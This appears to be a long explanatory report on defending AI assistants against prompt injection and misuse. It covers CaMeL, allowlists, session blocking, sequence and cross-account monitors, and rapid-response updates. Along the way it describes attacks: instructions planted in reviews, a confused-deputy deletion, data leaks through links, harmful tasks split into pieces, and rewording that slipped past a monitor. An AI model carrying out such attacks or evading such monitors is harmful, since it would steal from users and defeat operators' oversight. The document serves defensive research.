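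It is often hard to know in advance which tools a task will require. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested a defence in which the model chooses its tools before it starts work and loses access to all the others. On the banking tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated assistants, none of 576 attacks succeeded, but the assistant completed only 25.0% of its tasks, down from 86.6%. Only 4.3% of the attacks had succeeded with no defence, so the assistant lost much of its usefulness for a small gain in security.

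Developers can also make an application read-only by default, so that it can read data but needs special permission to change anything. This does not stop the application from revealing what it reads. The restriction can also fail if other software makes changes in response to a request that appears only to read data, as happened in an experiment described below.

A list of permitted destinations limits where the application can send data or money. The shop might pay refunds only to the card the customer originally used. The list has to cover every possible route, and EchoLeak showed that attackers can find a route that the developers of a major product missed. *The Same Zero* describes a simpler mistake in its own code check. The check looked for an email's recipient in fields with names such as "recipient", but AgentDojo's email tool used "recipients", "cc" and "bcc".

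A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files and networks a program can reach. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, note that a sandbox cannot prevent the misuse of something it allows. If the sandbox lets an assistant send email, an attacker can still try to trick the assistant into sending private data in a plausible message. A coding assistant's code may also be run outside the sandbox. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a manipulated assistant could put a harmful web request in the code instead of making the request itself.

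Finally, the application can request a person's approval before taking an action. People can judge things that code cannot, such as whether a customer's story is believable, but they may also approve requests without reading them.

### Why the limit has to be in code

Developers can write limits on an application's data and actions into the system prompt or the program around the model. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, tested a limit in the system prompt. They built a concert-ticket website, TicketOracle, with an assistant whose only tool fetched web addresses. The computer running the website also ran an administrative interface that accepted requests only from that computer. Outsiders could not reach this interface but the assistant could, which made the assistant a confused deputy.

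Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried four direct attacks, which aimed to discover whether a service was running, read users' records, delete records, and make a change that produced no visible reply. The tool was meant only for lookups, but the administrative interface deleted a record whenever anything fetched the right address. In a fifth, indirect attack, they planted instructions in a concert review that the assistant would read when an ordinary user asked about the event.

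They then added a list of permitted addresses to the system prompt and told the model to refuse all others. This stopped all four direct attacks on all seven models but did not always stop the indirect one. The table shows how many of the ten attempts at each attack succeeded on each model.

| Model | Direct attacks, no list | Indirect attack, no list | Indirect attack, list in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
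| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 of 40 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 36 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 17 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 13 of 40 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The result shows that a limit in the prompt is just another instruction, which a model may ignore after reading something that contradicts it. A developer who tested only the direct attacks would have thought the list was completely reliable. The rise from 6 to 10 does not prove that the list made Llama easier to attack, because Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian added text to the second attack to get around the list. The ten attempts also took place within a single conversation, so they were not independent.

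In *The Same Zero*, no attacks succeeded against a defence that consisted only of a stricter prompt in the study's own tests, but 1.9% succeeded on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The attacks in the study's own tests had failed because the model refused them, not because anything made them impossible.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the model supply only an event's identifier instead of a web address. The program would then check the identifier and construct the address. Network rules could also block the assistant's requests to internal addresses, and the administrative interface could require a login instead of trusting every request from the same computer. The shop can use the same approach for orders. The model supplies an order number, and the program looks for it only among the logged-in customer's orders.

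### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", suggests a simple way to decide which access is dangerous. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one application all three of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to text that an attacker could have written
- a way to send information to the outside world

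An attacker can use the text to make such an application read the private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three closes this route. Willison lists more than a dozen products with flaws of this kind, and writes that their makers usually fixed them by blocking the outgoing channel. (Short rules of this sort have become popular with developers of AI agents, and Meta published its own "Agents Rule of Two" in October 2025.)

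Finding every outgoing channel can be difficult. An application that cannot send email may still display an image from an outside server or a link for the user to click, and either can carry stolen data in its web address. Users can also create the dangerous combination by connecting tools from different suppliers. One tool might read private files and another public web pages, and neither supplier can control what happens when someone uses both.

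The trifecta only tests for data theft. An assistant that pays a fraudulent refund costs the shop money without revealing any private data, so developers need to separately consider payments and other changes the assistant can make.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to build an application so that untrusted text has little control over its actions.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
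|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | Make the model choose the wrong action from the set |
| Plan, then execute | The model decides on its actions before it reads any untrusted text | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | An isolated model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Cause a false answer about the attacker's own document |
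| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Falsify a value that the second model extracts, such as an address |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and uses isolated models to read untrusted text | Falsify the data that the program handles |
| Context minimization | The application removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the action that the model chose before the removal |

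Some patterns limit an application's flexibility more than others. An action selector suits a service with a few standard requests, but it cannot handle requests the developers did not foresee. Writing a program for each task allows many more requests, but gives attackers more data to falsify.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, and recommend building agents for specific applications instead. They support this with ten worked designs, including a recruitment assistant and a medical chatbot, not with measured attack rates. The best evidence on the benefits and drawbacks of such designs comes from CaMeL, which uses the "code, then execute" pattern.

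### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper. CaMeL builds on the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison explains CaMeL with an example from the paper. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's email address.

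A privileged model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a plan in a restricted version of the programming language Python. In simplified form, the plan might be:

```
notes = find_meeting_notes()
name = ask_reader("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
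send_email(address, document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan line by line. When the plan calls for reading the notes, the interpreter passes them to a quarantined model that has no tools. This model returns a value in a fixed format, such as an email address, and the interpreter stores it under the name "address". The privileged model, which chose the actions, never receives the value, so instructions hidden in the notes cannot reach it.

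But this separation does not stop an attacker from using the notes to change Bob's address. The assistant would then carry out the intended plan but send the document to the attacker. Willison acknowledges that his dual LLM pattern had this weakness.

CaMeL deals with it by labelling each value with where it came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). A value inherits the labels of whatever the program used to produce it, so an address extracted from untrusted notes is also untrusted.

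Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that examines the call and its labels, then allows or denies the call. The policy for sending email might require a trusted recipient. Here the address came from untrusted notes, so the interpreter would stop before sending the document and could ask the user to confirm the address.

### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL is designed to prevent untrusted text from adding actions to the plan, which security researchers call control-flow integrity. If the plan contains a choice, such as "send a reminder if the meeting is tomorrow", the text can still influence which option the program takes. Whether an attacker can misuse data within the plan depends on the policies, which somebody has to write for each tool and keep up to date.

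The labels must also be accurate. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two ways for secret information to escape CaMeL's tracking. In the first, a program changes a public value only if a secret condition is true. CaMeL labels the value as secret if the program changes it, but not if the program leaves it alone, so someone who sees the unchanged value can work out that the condition was false. In the second, software reruns a plan after a policy blocks it. Whether a block occurred can reveal one small fact about a secret, and repeated runs can reveal the rest.

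These flaws are in an implementation rather than in the general idea, and an attacker could presumably exploit them only when a plan has a suitable structure. Garby and colleagues built an alternative whose tracking rules have a computer-checked proof. An assistant running on it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

Another gap appears when several assistants work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes a system of three assistants, each with its own CaMeL protection. One reads a database, one coordinates the work and one sends messages. The coordinator puts text from the database into its request to the messaging assistant, which treats the whole request as trusted. An instruction hidden in the database can therefore change the messaging assistant's plan. Every attack that succeeded against this setup worked this way. The solution was to pass data between assistants separately from instructions,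 so that the data keeps its labels.

CaMeL's policies are also hard to apply to rules about a sequence of actions, because each policy checks a single tool call. For example, the shop might require that every return it opens eventually ends in a refund or a refusal. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT adds a check of the entire plan before it runs. It converts the plan into a model of its possible paths and searches for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the privileged model can use that example to repair the plan. This avoids wasting time on a plan that would fail near the end, but CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it can reject some safe plans.

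### How many tasks CaMeL completes

AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks covering office work, Slack, banking and travel. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of them. A revised version of the CaMeL paper gives 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

Other researchers have measured larger losses. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in a test but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. SecureClaw's developers ran this comparison using an adapted version of CaMeL's published code, so it may not show CaMeL at its best. Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

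*Can CaMeLs Talk?* measured the effect of the separation alone, with no policies that could block an action. On a benchmark of professional tasks shared between several assistants, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the model had to finish its plan before seeing any data. An ordinary assistant that opens a file and finds a reference to a second file can open that one too, but CaMeL can do so only if its plan allowed for it.

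The choice of policy can matter as much as the separation. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested two policies with the same enforcement software on AgentDojo. The assistant completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks with neither policy, 62.5% with rules based on the source of each value, and 33.2% with a stricter policy on the flow of information.

CaMeL also takes more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended assistant on the median AgentDojo task. *Kairos* (2026) describes an approach that takes less computation, in which a fixed policy decides most cases and a model is consulted only about the rest. This increased token use on ordinary tasks by 17.7%.

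Whether these drawbacks are worth accepting depends partly on how well the model resists attacks by itself. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, none of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the benchmark showed no security benefit for that model. But those attacks were fixed, and when Kurakin and colleagues used attackers that adapted, Gemini 4 Argon failed in about a third of scenarios. A guarantee that holds whatever the attacker writes is most useful against attacks that benchmarks don't include.

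### Limits for the refund assistant

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted and the documents as suspect. This suits an office assistant, whose user wants it to work properly, but the shop's customer may be the attacker. If a dishonest customer asks for a refund, CaMeL will make a plan to pay it and protect that plan from interference by anyone else. The shop therefore needs limits that also apply to the person making the request.

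The action selector pattern is a good starting point. The model can turn a message into a lookup, a refund request or a transfer to a person, with an order number and a reason from a fixed list. The program then checks the order and the amount as usual, confirms that the item has not already been refunded, and sends the money only to the original card.

The assistant also reads reviews, which gives it all three parts of Willison's trifecta if its replies can contain links or images. The shop could remove one part by allowing links only to its own pages. It could also use the map-reduce pattern to keep the reviews away from private data. An isolated model would read each review and record only whether the customer found the product reliable, easy to use or good value. A malicious review could then improve the product's score, but no more than an ordinary fake review could.

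Context minimization helps prevent promises such as the Chevrolet chatbot's agreement to sell a car for one dollar. Once the model has identified the request, the program can remove the customer's message and have the model write its reply from the approved result alone. The customer then cannot use that message to persuade the model to add a discount, but the model also cannot respond to anything else in it, such as a complaint about the delivery driver.

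A customer who lies about a broken kettle can still get a refund within these limits, and a cap on each refund does not limit the total. With a cap of $50, 500 fake accounts could claim $25,000. The shop could add a daily limit on automatic refunds and have its staff handle the rest. An attacker could still reach the limit and delay honest customers' refunds, but could not take more than that amount in automatic refunds each day.

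### Problems that limits cannot solve

An application that can only write text can still mislead the person who reads it. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to email the day's schedule to a manager. A fixed plan prevents text hidden in the calendar from changing the recipient or the action, but the text can still change the contents of the email. Tallam and Miller add that CaMeL does not check its final answer for misleading content. A summary might repeat a planted instruction to forward a file, and the user might follow it.

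Limits are also harder to set for open-ended agents. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. A plan written before the agent sees the screen has to allow for login pages, pop-up windows and failed clicks. The average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of the strongest models.

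Policies are also less useful for agents that work by clicking on a screen. A policy can check the recipient of an email, but the same click might close a window or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues showed that a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could lead an agent to an attacker's website. The agent's plan already included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the attacker did not have to add an action. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to verify each click, but found attacks that exploited weaknesses in both checks.

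Applications often refer a request to a person when their rules don't settle it. Suppose the shop's staff review 200 large refunds a day, of which two are fraudulent. They will see 99 honest requests for every fraudulent one, and may start approving them out of habit. Willison warns of the same habit in people whose assistants constantly ask for permission, and notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing message when tired from travelling. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attentive reviewer can also miss stolen data in an email, because it can be hidden in characters that do not appear on the screen.

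Tallam and Miller propose that an assistant ask for approval less often. It would read public information without asking, request a quick confirmation for changes within the user's own files, and require stronger approval for payments or outgoing email. This seems sensible, but they did not test it on people. A request is also easier to judge if it includes the relevant facts. An employee who sees that a customer has claimed four broken kettles since March can make a better decision than one who sees only an amount and an "approve" button.

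### The position of the UK National Cyber Security Centre

In a December 2025 article for the National Cyber Security Centre, David C advises organisations to reduce both the chance of a successful attack and the damage it can do. He recommends deterministic safeguards that constrain what the system can do, rather than relying only on keeping malicious text away from the model. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests an LLM may not be suitable for the task.

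By that standard, the shop could reasonably let its assistant pay small refunds, because it can afford to lose a few of them to fraud. A bank would need a much stronger reason to let an assistant transfer a customer's savings.

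## Blocking users or sessions after repeated suspicious attempts

A filter that judges each message separately treats a customer's fiftieth attempt at a fraudulent refund just like the first. Other defences remember what has already happened, which engineers call keeping state. The shop's program could use such a memory in several ways:

- End a session once a filter has flagged a set number of messages in it.
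- Tighten the checks as suspicion grows, for example by sending every refund request to staff after the first flag.
- Limit how many messages anyone can send in an hour or a day.
- Suspend the customer's account, so that opening a new session no longer helps.

*THRD* (2026) defends against jailbreaks spread over several messages. It keeps a running risk score that takes the conversation's history into account and adds a penalty if risk has been rising from turn to turn. After a single refusal, it refuses everything else in the conversation, on the reasoning that later messages probably continue the same attack.

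In the Gandalf replay, ending sessions at the third flag stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past every filter. A result like this depends on four conditions:

- Attacks usually take several tries.
- The filters notice some of the failed tries.
- The developer can link the tries to one attacker.
- Honest users seldom trigger the filters.

A rate limit works even if no filter detects anything. With a limit of 20 messages a day, an attacker who needs 1,000 attempts has to spread them over 50 days.

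### How often honest customers reach the limit

Suppose a filter wrongly flags each honest message with probability p, independently of the others. A session of L messages survives a limit of T flags if it collects fewer than T. The probability of this is a binomial sum:

P(survive) = Σ C(L, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ᴸ⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to T − 1.

Each term is the probability of exactly k flags, and C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose the k flagged messages. Pfister and colleagues averaged this formula over session lengths to estimate the effect on legitimate users.

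With GPT-4o-mini, the combined defence wrongly flagged 2.2% of ordinary prompts and 32.2% of borderline ones. If users are blocked at their third flag, the probability of avoiding a block over ten ordinary messages is 0.999, the sum of the probabilities of zero, one and two flags (0.801, 0.180 and 0.018). Over ten borderline messages, it is about 0.33 (0.021, 0.097 and 0.208). The table gives the probability of avoiding a block under other limits.

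| Flags that trigger a block | 10 ordinary messages | 100 ordinary messages | 10 borderline messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| 5 | over 0.999 | 0.93 | 0.81 |

At these rates, a rule that blocks after a single flag would lock out one in five ordinary customers within ten messages. The column for 100 messages shows why a limit that suits a session may not suit an account. If the shop never deleted old flags, most regular customers would eventually reach three flags. The program should therefore let flags expire, or compare the number of flags with the number of messages.

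The formula also assumes that every customer is equally likely to be wrongly flagged, but some people often ask suspicious-looking questions. Suppose 1,000 customers a day send ten messages each and the filter wrongly flags 2.2% of all messages. If every customer faces the same risk, about one a day reaches three flags. Now suppose the filter wrongly flags 32.2% of the messages from 50 of these customers and only 0.6% of everyone else's. The overall rate is still about 2.2%, but about 34 customers a day reach three flags, nearly all of them from the group of 50. Developers therefore need to count flags per customer before choosing a limit.

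### Attacks that leave few flags

Blocking after repeated failures can't stop an attack that works the first time. Even if the filter notices every failure, a limit of three flags allows at least three attempts. If each attempt has a 6% chance of success, as in the shop's test, about one attacker in six (17%) still succeeds within three attempts, compared with 71% within 20.

The number of failures also depends on the existing defences. In Gandalf's general setup, successful players needed an average of four to seven prompts to beat the weak system prompt, and 16 to 22 once the game added the substring check. Counting flags therefore helps most when the underlying defences are fairly good.

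A harmful task split into innocent-looking requests may trigger almost no flags. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) split 253 harmful tasks into pieces and showed each piece separately to three guard classifiers, which labelled about 97% of the pieces harmless. The labels were arguably right, since only the combination was harmful. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem within one conversation, where every exchange stays below the filter's threshold but the conversation as a whole becomes unsafe.

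### Monitors that judge the whole sequence

A sequence monitor looks for a pattern across messages instead of counting verdicts on each one. Averaging the messages' risk scores does not work well. If every message scores 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5, the average stays at 0.4 however long the attacker persists. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) therefore adds the highest risk so far to measures of how persistent the risk is and how many kinds of suspicious content have appeared.

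This score detected 90.8% of 588 attack conversations and wrongly flagged 1.20% of 10,066 harmless ones. If one real conversation in 1,000 were an attack, the monitor would flag about 13 harmless conversations for every attack it caught. That might be acceptable if a flag only triggers a closer check, but not if it closes an account. The attacks and the harmless conversations also came from different collections, so some of the monitor's measured accuracy may come from differences unrelated to risk.

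Remembering earlier messages can also protect honest users, because context may explain a message that looks suspicious by itself. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested a detector that flags a conversation if any turn looks harmful. When the detector could also read the user's earlier messages, its false alarms fell from 51% of harmless conversations to 22%, and its misses fell from 6.3% of harmful conversations to 4.2%. Blocking every flagged conversation would still have interrupted many harmless ones.

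*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) studies users who split forbidden biology and cybersecurity questions into harmless-looking parts. It measures detection by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. An ordinary guard classifier that checked one part at a time scored 0.60.

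The researchers first gave a monitor only each user's most recent queries, but an attacker could push the revealing ones out of its memory by asking many harmless questions. Their improved monitor kept up to 30 of the most suspicious queries from the user's whole history. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large Llama model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller guard classifier that they had trained on such attacks. Harmless filler still caused many more false alarms, because it made attackers' histories look more like those of other users.

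A monitor also has to act before the attacker has everything they need. On the synthetic tasks in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), monitors that focused on an agent's actions raised their first flag within the harmful part of a divided task in only 33% to 50% of cases. The monitors also flagged requests that the model had already refused. A refused attack is worth counting as an attempt, but a developer who treats it as completed misuse might suspend someone for a single bad question.

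Long sessions don't have to produce many false alarms. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the longest of which had about a million tokens. In a separate test, the probe caught most of the successful attacks by outside testers. *Conf-Guard* (2026) uses statistics to calibrate when to halt a conversation, instead of applying the same arbitrary cutoff to every message.

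### Linking attempts to one attacker

An attacker with many accounts can spread flagged attempts across them. Brown et al. (2025) assume that the provider can trace a user's queries to one account, but note that switching accounts costs money and may itself look unusual.

The cost can be enough to deter petty fraud. In the earlier example, each $30 refund takes 100 attempts and costs the attacker $10 on average. If the filter flags 80% of attempts and the shop suspends an account at its third flag, each account lasts 3/0.8, or 3.75, attempts on average. The attacker then needs about 27 accounts per refund. If each account costs $1 to set up, the attacker spends about $37 in total to get a $30 refund.

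Providers can also look for related activity across accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that groups requests with similar meanings, regardless of who sent them. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads its requests together and decides whether they belong to one attack. Only a small share of requests need this slower check.

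With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of attacks while refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. A monitor that read each conversation separately caught 55% at the same false alarm rate. The first monitor's advantage shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew, so it could be smaller in a real service, where attacks may be much rarer.

Six testers who could see the monitor's scores and groupings then attacked it for two months, using more than 1,000 user IDs. They found that changing the vocabulary could split one attack across several groups, so the researchers revised the monitor. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same text after changing accounts. But Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who puts enough effort into disguising the pieces can still evade it.

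Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, show that part of this problem would remain even for a perfect classifier. Suppose an attacker needs an answer that 20 honest people also request, all 21 requests come from new accounts, and nothing distinguishes the attacker's. If the defence blocks all such requests half of the time, it stops half of the attacks and refuses an average of ten honest people. For an attacker who tries once, the lowest achievable success rate is

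1 − B/D,

where B is the average number of honest requests blocked and D is the number that the defence would have to block to stop every attack. In this example D is 20. Better protection therefore always means refusing more honest people.

Attackers are more likely to succeed if they can retry. If the defence has an independent 50% chance of blocking each attempt, the probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. Attackers can see which requests get through, but the defender never finds out whether a block was correct.

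Sun and colleagues tested ten defences on 91 harmful programming tasks, each divided into separate requests, and on 11,393 honest requests for the same kinds of help. No defence stopped the attacks while keeping refusals to at most 1% of those honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. One defence failed even though it had been told exactly what each request would contribute to a harmful task, so misunderstanding the requests did not cause its failure.

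Blocking works better if honest requests come from recognisable, returning users, because the defence can then be stricter with newcomers. The shop can also count refund claims per payment card, even when the customer changes accounts, because a refund needs an order and a card. The operator of a general chatbot has less information about its users and may have to ask for identification, which takes away some of their privacy and shuts some of them out. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that people with Russian passports complained of suspensions after such checks. Anthropic said it uses verification for security and compliance, but did not confirm that nationality was the reason for the suspensions.

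The opposite mistake is to treat several people as one. If a family shares an account, or a company's staff all use the same login, their false flags add up and ordinary use can reach the limit, as in the column for 100 messages.

### An earlier attempt with image classifiers

Researchers had already tried tracking queries to protect image classifiers. An attacker who cannot see inside a classifier can submit many slightly altered copies of an image and use the answers to find one that it mislabels. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of queries and looking for sequences that suggest such a search. The paper also introduced "query blinding", a class of attacks designed to evade this kind of defence.

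*Blacklight* (2020) criticised the 2019 defence for resetting its detector after each detection, which left it open to a persistent attacker with several accounts. Blacklight's own method of comparing queries initially looked strong, cutting the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023).

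Later attacks bypassed Blacklight, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), which also notes that defences based on similarity can mistake a series of stills from a security camera for an attack. A later defence with adjustable thresholds also failed against an attack that adapted to it. Tracking text may be even harder, because an attacker can completely reword a request and keep its meaning. However, the reuse that Brown and colleagues observed suggests that many attackers don't do this.

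### Why indirect attacks break the scheme

In an indirect attack, the person in the session is the victim. Suppose an attacker plants instructions in a kettle review that a shop's assistant reads whenever a customer asks about that kettle. If the filter flags the review each time, a three-flag limit would end the session of a customer who asks three questions about the kettle, without affecting the attacker.

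An attacker could even trigger the block deliberately by planting text that looks suspicious enough to set off the filter, even if it can't manipulate the model. This could lock out customers who ask about a rival's product, and if the shop suspends accounts automatically, they would stay locked out after the session ends. A stricter limit makes this attack easier.

An application can avoid blocking innocent users by counting flags against the source of the suspicious text instead of the user's session. If 500 customers each ask one question about a kettle with a malicious review, each session has at most one flag, but the review has 500. The shop can then hide the review and investigate its author. Bunq could similarly have counted flags against the sender of a bank transfer. This method requires the application to record where each piece of text came from, and it helps less with anonymously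 published web pages.

The Gandalf trial provides no evidence on this problem. Pfister and colleagues excluded the summarization setup, which simulates indirect attacks, from their analysis of session blocking. Even in that setup, the player who wrote the hostile text was also the person in the session.

### Account bans and appeals

Anthropic bans accounts and says it may also warn or suspend users. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes both automatic detection and reports from users. For the second half of 2024, Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million banned accounts, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 successful appeals. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals.

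The numbers have since risen much higher. *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 as 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals. About 11% of appeals therefore succeeded, up from about 4% in late 2024.

The low success rate could mean that most bans were correct, though the article treats it as a sign that appeals are almost useless. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, but how many of the other 11.4 million were mistakes is unknown, because the owners of about 97% of banned accounts never appealed. Some may have been fraudsters who had other accounts, and others honest people who gave up. The bans also cover every kind of violation, so the figures don't show how often people lost their accounts over suspected prompt attacks.

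Explaining a block helps honest users appeal but, as with refusals, it also helps attackers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic agreed in June 2026 to tell people when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns. The shop could tell a blocked customer that it has restricted the account and how to reach a person, without revealing which messages counted towards the block or how many flags it allows.

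## Updating defences as new attacks appear

When developers close a fraudster's account, they also have to change the defences, because the weakness remains and somebody else can use the same trick the next day.

### The update cycle

Suppose fraudsters discover that the shop's assistant pays refunds more readily when a message includes a fake damage report from a courier. The developers could respond in six steps:

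1. Find the attack. They might notice a rise in refunds, hear from an outside researcher, or discover the trick in their own tests.
2. Confirm it. Staff check that the reports are fake, since some honest customers will send real ones.
3. Generate variants. A language model writes many more fake reports, along with similar harmless messages.
4. Change a defence. The developers add a rule, retrain the guard classifier or retrain the assistant's own model.
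5. Test the change on new variants, on older attacks and on ordinary customers' messages.
6. Release it, perhaps to a few customers first, and keep the old version ready in case something goes wrong.

Software can help confirm that a suspected jailbreak works. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes a monitor that identifies jailbreaks by checking whether they make a model answer requests already known to be harmful.

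Skipping the fifth step can let false refusals add up over many updates. If the shop adds 30 rules in a year and each blocks a different 0.1% of honest messages, together they block 3%. Retraining a classifier can also make it worse at catching attacks it used to recognise.

### When an update helps

An update prevents harm if developers find the attack early, write a fix that also stops close variants, and release it before attackers have done most of the damage.

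Suppose the fake reports cost the shop 40 refunds a day at $30 each, or $1,200 a day. If the developers take five days to notice and one day to release a fix, the shop loses $7,200. Releasing the fix in half a day would save $600, while noticing after two days would save $3,600. If fraudsters can get past the fix by rewording the report, the losses soon start again.

The developers can also limit the damage before they have a fix, for example by sending all refunds with courier reports to staff.

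Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) add in *Rapid Response* that this approach suits attacks in which each success does little harm. A shop can absorb a few improper refunds while it fixes the flaw, but an update cannot undo the theft of a customer database or take back dangerous instructions a model has already given out.

### Learning from one example of each attack

Peng and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, tested how well a defence could learn from very few examples. They gave the defence between one and a few successful examples of each of six known jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote variants of these examples that asked for other harmful things, with 1,000 attempts per strategy.

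They used the variants in five ways: retraining a guard classifier on them, having a model write text patterns to block, training a simple classifier on numerical representations of prompts, showing the guard similar past attacks, and adding a protective instruction to each user's message. Each method protected three models, GPT-4o and two smaller open ones.

Retraining the guard worked best. Given one example of each strategy, it reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on altered versions of the strategies. Text patterns also worked well on attacks of the same kind, but their effectiveness dropped more on the altered versions, presumably because they depended more on the wording.

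The generated variants accounted for much of the benefit. Including them lowered the attack success rate against the retrained guard from about 12% to about 1.3%, averaged over both kinds of test.

The retrained guard refused only slightly more harmless messages than before. However, Peng and colleagues took both the training and the test examples of harmless messages from the same public collection of chatbot conversations. They acknowledge that the guard may partly have learned what messages in that collection look like, so it could refuse more harmless messages in an application whose users write differently.

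Peng and colleagues used the altered strategies to test whether a fix also covers variants of an attack, but they chose those strategies in advance. They did not search for new attacks against the retrained guard, and they warn that attackers who know how the updates work might exploit them.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rapid Poison* that Anthropic updates its production safeguards as new attacks appear, and that attackers who get examples into the update cycle can corrupt the classifier it trains. Developers therefore have to protect the training data as well as the application.

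### Borrowing from malware protection

*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system modelled on antivirus software. All six authors work at Cisco, which runs the system for business customers. They assume that attackers can bypass every detector under some conditions, so they focus on delivering fixes faster.

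Software collects new research papers and security reports every night. It gives each threat a priority score between 0 and 5,

P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3,

where T is the priority of the attack technique, M the priority of the affected models, S the credibility of the source and E the ease of carrying out the attack. A technique with T = 5, M = 4, S = 2 and E = 4 scores 11/3, or about 3.7. Analysts review the threats that score above a threshold. The formula gives them a sensible way to order their work, but Swanda and colleagues don't test whether it predicts which attacks customers later face.

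Analysts first write a signature, a rule that matches text typical of the attack. They can release it quickly because they can check in advance which stored messages it would block. Meanwhile, the company generates training data for its detection models, which should recognise a wider range of variants of the attack. Releasing a new model takes several days to weeks.

Cisco takes this long because a bad update can block legitimate work for every customer at once. A new model first runs in shadow mode, where it labels real traffic without blocking anything. Staff compare its results with the current version's, then move customers over gradually. The old version stays available so staff can switch back immediately.

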